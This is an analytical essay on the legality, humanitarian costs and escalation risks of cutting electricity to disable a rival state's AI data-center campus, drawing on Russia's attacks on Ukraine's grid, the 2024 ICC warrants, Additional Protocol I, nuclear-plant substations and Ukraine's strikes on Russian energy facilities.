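Ukrainian hospitals have to keep backup generators, but these don't power everything, and usually not the elevators. A three-day outage in Dnipro in 2024 forced a district hospital to move its staff and patients elsewhere. People who depend on oxygen machines at home have even less protection. Older people told UN investigators that they stayed in unheated apartments during air raids because they feared getting trapped in an elevator on the way to a shelter.

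Nobody has a good count of the people who fell ill or died because of the outages. The casualty figures mainly cover people near the explosions, so they are a poor measure of the harm the campaign did. The UN monitors wrote in 2024 that the long-term harm would probably exceed what they had measured so far.

### A campus and its neighbors

Disabling an AI campus on a shared grid can cause this kind of harm in two ways. The simpler is that the attack also cuts off everyone who depends on the same equipment. Suppose a substation supplies a one-gigawatt campus and 100 megawatts to the surrounding towns. Vogt and Kollars estimate that 20 megawatts serve 15,000 to 20,000 American homes. At that rate, stopping the campus by disabling the substation would also cut off 75,000 to 100,000 homes. The towns would probably get their power back before the campus, since low-voltage lines that can't power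 a campus can keep a town's water and hospitals running, as they did in Odesa.

The campus can also harm its neighbors by staying on. If an attack leaves the whole region short of electricity and the government puts AI first, other customers have to give up the gigawatt that the campus uses, which is enough for 750,000 to a million homes. In June 2024, Ukraine instead gave priority to communities near the front as a humanitarian measure. Backup power doesn't fully solve this problem, because a one-gigawatt campus running on diesel would burn about 8,500 times the 700 liters of generator fuel that some Ukrainian medical facilities each use in a day.

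If a data center campus has its own power plant, disabling the plant mostly affects the campus, and nearby homes keep their usual electricity supply. The main exception is an attack on the gas supply, which could leave other people without heating, especially where homes are heated with gas.

But attacking that plant means bombing the campus grounds, so the power cut that harms civilians least is also the hardest to distinguish from a direct strike. A direct strike endangers the people who work on the site and may interrupt services such as banking, but it doesn't freeze pipes in the next town.

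### When electrical equipment is a lawful target

A state that wants to attack a rival's AI project has to answer two separate legal questions: whether it may use force at all, and whether it may hit this particular target. Duke University's *Is attacking the electricity infrastructure used by civilians always a war crime?* (2022) stresses that Russia's illegal invasion doesn't make every Russian strike a war crime, and that Ukraine has to obey the laws of war even though it is the victim.

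The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Training an AI model isn't an armed attack, so a state would have to stretch the idea of self-defense a long way to justify a strike to stop it. The prohibition applies to a missile strike on the grid as well as one on the server halls.

In an armed conflict, the main test of what may be attacked comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, and attacking it on purpose is illegal.

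Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, applied this test to power grids in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022). A substation that supplies an air base can be a military objective even if homes use far more of its power than the base does. But an attacker has to judge each part of the grid separately. A substation stays civilian if the armed forces don't rely on it and an attacker can strike the rest of the grid without hitting it.

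Governments and lawyers disagree about how broadly the test applies. The American military's law of war manual treats power stations as important enough to "usually" qualify. It also accepts attacks on industries that merely finance a war, a position that Schmitt says most states and experts reject. The UN monitors interpret the test much more narrowly. They think destroying a plant mainly to reduce the grid's total supply gives an attacker an advantage too remote to count as definite.

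A transformer that supplies only an AI campus would share the campus's legal status. If an army uses models that run there, both are probably military objectives. A campus still training a model is a harder case, because future military use counts only if reliable evidence makes it highly likely. Fear that the finished model might one day give its owner world dominance would probably not be enough.

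Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must take feasible precautions. If two targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that puts fewer civilians in danger. American practice has moved in this direction. In 1991 the US-led coalition disrupted nearly the whole Iraqi grid so that Iraq couldn't route power around the damage. After much criticism, the coalition that invaded in 2003 struck only distribution, not power plants, and chose some of its weapons to limit lasting harm.

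The last test is proportionality, which makes an attack illegal if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Schmitt says that inconvenience and lost income don't count, even when severe, but foreseeable illness from cold or from dirty water does. An attack on a transformer might therefore be lawful in summer but unlawful in winter, when a power cut can leave homes without heat.

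Schmitt also says that political, economic and psychological gains aren't military advantages. This complicates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a state that cuts a campus's power to frighten a government into slowing its AI development is seeking such a gain. The state could count only the outage's effect on its rival's military operations as a military advantage.

### The warrants of 2024

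In March 2024 the International Criminal Court announced arrest warrants for Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash and Admiral Viktor Sokolov over the strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations, Courthouse News reported. Kobylash commanded Russia's long-range aviation and Sokolov its Black Sea Fleet when the strikes took place, according to ThePrint. On June 24 the judges issued two more warrants, for Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff.

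All four warrants cover the first winter, from October 10, 2022, to March 9, 2023, and include the same three charges. Two are war crimes, one for aiming attacks at civilian objects and the other for harming civilians far out of proportion to the military gain. The third is the crime against humanity of inhumane acts, which the judges based on what they saw as a state policy of attacking a civilian population.

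In *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), the International Criminal Court's judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects. They accepted that some of the installations may have been military objectives, but considered the expected harm to civilians from striking those "clearly excessive" compared with the military advantage. A defendant therefore can't escape both charges just by showing that a power plant also supplied an arms factory. The International Bar Association's *Strategy of darkness* adds that wanting to break a population's morale doesn't turn a civilian power plant into a military objective.

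The judges issued the warrants on "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. The court has kept the warrants' contents secret to protect witnesses, so outsiders can't see which strikes the judges considered or how they weighed them. Russia's Security Council called the Shoigu warrant "hot air" and said the court has no jurisdiction over Russia, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

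The International Criminal Court can act on Russia's strikes because they hit Ukraine, which had accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China is a member. If one of them attacked an AI campus on the other's territory, the commanders would face little risk of prosecution by the court, although the same conduct could still be a war crime.

A United Nations commission of inquiry went further than the court in October 2026, concluding that Russian authorities had intentionally attacked civilian objects and committed crimes against humanity (United Nations, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure*, 2026). In 2023 the commission had found that the attacks caused excessive civilian harm and might amount to a crime against humanity. Its later conclusion relied partly on the accounts of 255 people who had lived through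 the previous winter. The investigators thought the commanders knew that the heating plants they targeted in large cities were indispensable to residents.

### Russia's answer

Russia's ambassador told the Security Council in November 2022 that Russia was hitting energy infrastructure used to supply Ukrainian units, to destroy its opponents' military potential. Russia held the same position four years later. Its UN mission said that the commission had relied on "falsified data" and that Russia didn't recognize its mandate, according to ABC News' *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking energy grid* (2026).

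Part of the claim is plausible. Ukrainian arms factories, railways and bases use electricity, and many of the sites Russia hit were probably military objectives. *Justice for Victims of Missile Attacks in Ukraine* (Opinio Juris, 2024) acknowledges that it is often impossible to separate the civilian and military uses of energy infrastructure cleanly.

Russia defends attacking the grid as a whole, but the law requires a reason for each target. In October 2022, Schmitt thought there was too little evidence to call the strikes indiscriminate or to say that their main purpose was terror. Five weeks later, in a second article for the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), he concluded that both were probably true. By then Russia had hit so many sites that it could hardly have checked the military use of each one, and the strikes had done little to hinder Ukraine's army.

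The UN commission answered the claim in much the same way, citing how widespread the attacks were, their effect on the population over time and the civilian use of some of the targets (deHahn, 2026, *Russia 'committed war crimes' making civilians suffer in Ukraine, UN inquiry says*). The heating plants are the hardest targets for Russia to explain, because hot water for apartments contributes very little to military action.

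Two American military lawyers quoted in an opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) were more cautious than the UN. One thought that "at least some" of the attacks were illegal, and the other found it hard to identify a definite crime. The disagreement is mostly about whether individual strikes can be proved illegal. A state that hit one transformer serving one military AI campus would have a much better legal case than Russia.

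### Substations that serve nuclear plants

A nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its reactors, even after they shut down. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, and the radioactive material in its core still gives off around 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. The pumps that carry this heat away normally run on grid power, with diesel generators as backup. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, a tsunami then flooded most of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

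In its campaign against the grid, Russia hasn't directly struck the nuclear plants that Ukraine controls, but it has attacked substations that connect them to the grid. The UN monitors found that in 2024 such attacks, and grid disturbances from strikes elsewhere, sometimes caused reactors to shut down or disconnect temporarily. In January 2026 Russia targeted substations serving two plants but failed to disconnect either plant. Vitalii Zaichenko, the head of Ukrenergo, credited the protection that his own company had helped build around the substations.

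The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats the substations themselves as a safety problem. Global Rift reports that the agency has kept experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants since 2022 and has repeatedly sent missions to inspect the substations the plants rely on. In August 2024 the agency's director said he was increasingly worried about how vulnerable the energy infrastructure had become and what this meant for the safety of all the operating plants.

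So far the safeguards have worked and no reactor has melted down. But each time a plant loses its grid connection, its diesel generators have to start and keep running, and a long campaign can make this happen many times. Some AI companies have contracted for power from nuclear plants. If a data center campus shares a plant's grid connection, an attack aimed at the campus could disconnect the reactors. Additional Protocol I restricts attacks on military objectives near a nuclear plant if they could release dangerous radiation and cause severe civilian losses.

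### Bombing people into giving way

Russian military thinkers have spent more than twenty years developing operations that use massed long-range strikes to paralyze an opponent's infrastructure. Khakova and her co-authors write for the Modern War Institute that these operations aim to make the opponent give in without a battlefield breakthrough. Four years of such strikes haven't made Ukraine give in. The writers see this as confirming Robert Pape's finding in *Bombing to Win*, a well-known 1996 study of air power, that strategic air campaigns rarely coerce populations into political surrender.

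One reason may be that cold and frightened people can respond in other ways, such as leaving. In July 2024, nearly half of those interviewed as they left Ukraine said they were going because of shortages of electricity, water and heat. Most planned to return, and their leaving did nothing to help Russia.

Pape distinguished between punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will yield, and denial, which prevents the enemy from carrying out its plans. He thought denial worked much better. Cutting power to an AI campus is denial if the aim is only to stop the computing, and an outage delays a training run whether or not anyone's morale breaks. His finding therefore doesn't suggest that a grid strike would fail to cause a delay.

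It is a better reason to doubt that a grid strike would persuade a rival to abandon the project. If the blackout also spreads to homes, the attacker is punishing civilians, intentionally or not, and the rival government may find it harder to compromise afterward. The comparison is limited because Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and a government might value an AI project less. But MAIM rests on the assumption that states will see superintelligence as a matter of survival too.

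### Ukraine's strikes on Russia's grid

Ukraine has also retaliated in kind. From mid-October to November 1, 2025, it struck Russian energy facilities at least 15 times, mainly high-voltage substations and thermal power plants, according to Militarnyi's *15 Strikes in 15 Days* (2025), which cites the open-source tracker DroneBomber. The strikes caused emergency blackouts in at least seven regions. One reportedly cut off 50,000 customers and reduced production at nearby ammunition factories by a quarter. Another left 300,000 people without heat and hot water.

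According to the tracker, Ukraine disabled or damaged an estimated 1.5 to 2 gigawatts. That is probably under 2 percent of Russia's electricity production, which averages well over 100 gigawatts. Militarnyi's figure of 3 to 4 percent is too high, because it implies that Russia produces only about 50 gigawatts. Ukraine's own losses in 2024 equaled half of its winter peak demand.

The damage has still worried the Russian government. *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Russia's energy minister called the grid stable while listing mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment. It also reports that his ministry's draft decree acknowledged that sabotage was affecting electricity and heat output.

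The Public International Law & Policy Group (2025) argues that Ukraine's energy strikes are lawful and Russia's are not, because Ukraine attacks facilities that matter to the Russian military or earn money for the war, and tries to limit the effect on civilians. Strikes on power for ammunition factories fit this argument well. The case for attacking facilities because of the revenue they earn rests on the theory that Schmitt says most states reject. The loss of heat in Russian cities is also hard to reconcile with the argument. The UN human rights office reported Ukrainian attacks on electricity and heating in Russia's Belgorod region, and did not exempt them from its finding that attacks on energy infrastructure appear to have broken the law. The UN commission couldn't investigate how Ukraine's strikes affected Russian civilians, because Russia refused it access.

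For AI deterrence, the exchange suggests that a state that attacks a rival's grid should expect attacks on its own. If the attacker also has AI campuses, it could lose as much computing capacity as it disables.

### How a nuclear-armed state might respond

Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, did not use nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked its substations. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on nuclear retaliation, and it suggests that limited damage to a grid doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. But the damage was small, and the two countries had already been fighting for more than three years. If two nuclear powers were at peace, the first strike on a substation might start a war.

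The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, including one on civilian infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney cite it to argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project even by cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

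A government under repeated grid attacks would have reason to assume that a larger attack was coming. Military bases and command centers draw on the same grid, and although they have backup power, the government would expect an enemy to try to black them out before such an attack. It can't be sure what an incoming missile carries or whether the next one is meant for a data center campus or a city. The attacker may say that it only wants to delay an AI project, but the government couldn't verify that and would probably trust the claim less with every wave of strikes. Deaths from cold, or a reactor cut off from the grid, would add public pressure to retaliate.

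The attacker could reduce some of these fears by choosing equipment that serves only the campus, striking in mild weather, announcing its aim and offering to talk. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM, arguing that states can tell one another in advance, through official and unofficial channels, which AI projects they would find intolerable. The most dangerous kind of project, in which thousands of AIs do AI research by themselves, would take months, leaving time for warnings and small acts of sabotage. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also shows that a military can choose to do less lasting damage to a grid than it could, although the invasion itself was not limited.

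On this view a power cut is a usable lower step because it kills few people, the victim can restore power, and the attacker can stop after one cut. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attacker could count on the victim's restraint. They note that governments see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, and that the United States could threaten massive retaliation in advance for any attack on its AI projects. A state that had made such a threat would find it hard not to retaliate for even a brief blackout.

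The argument for power cuts is most convincing for a single strike whose damage the victim can soon repair, but such a strike delays the project by only days or weeks. To delay it longer, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly or do more lasting damage, and the attack would then look much less restrained.
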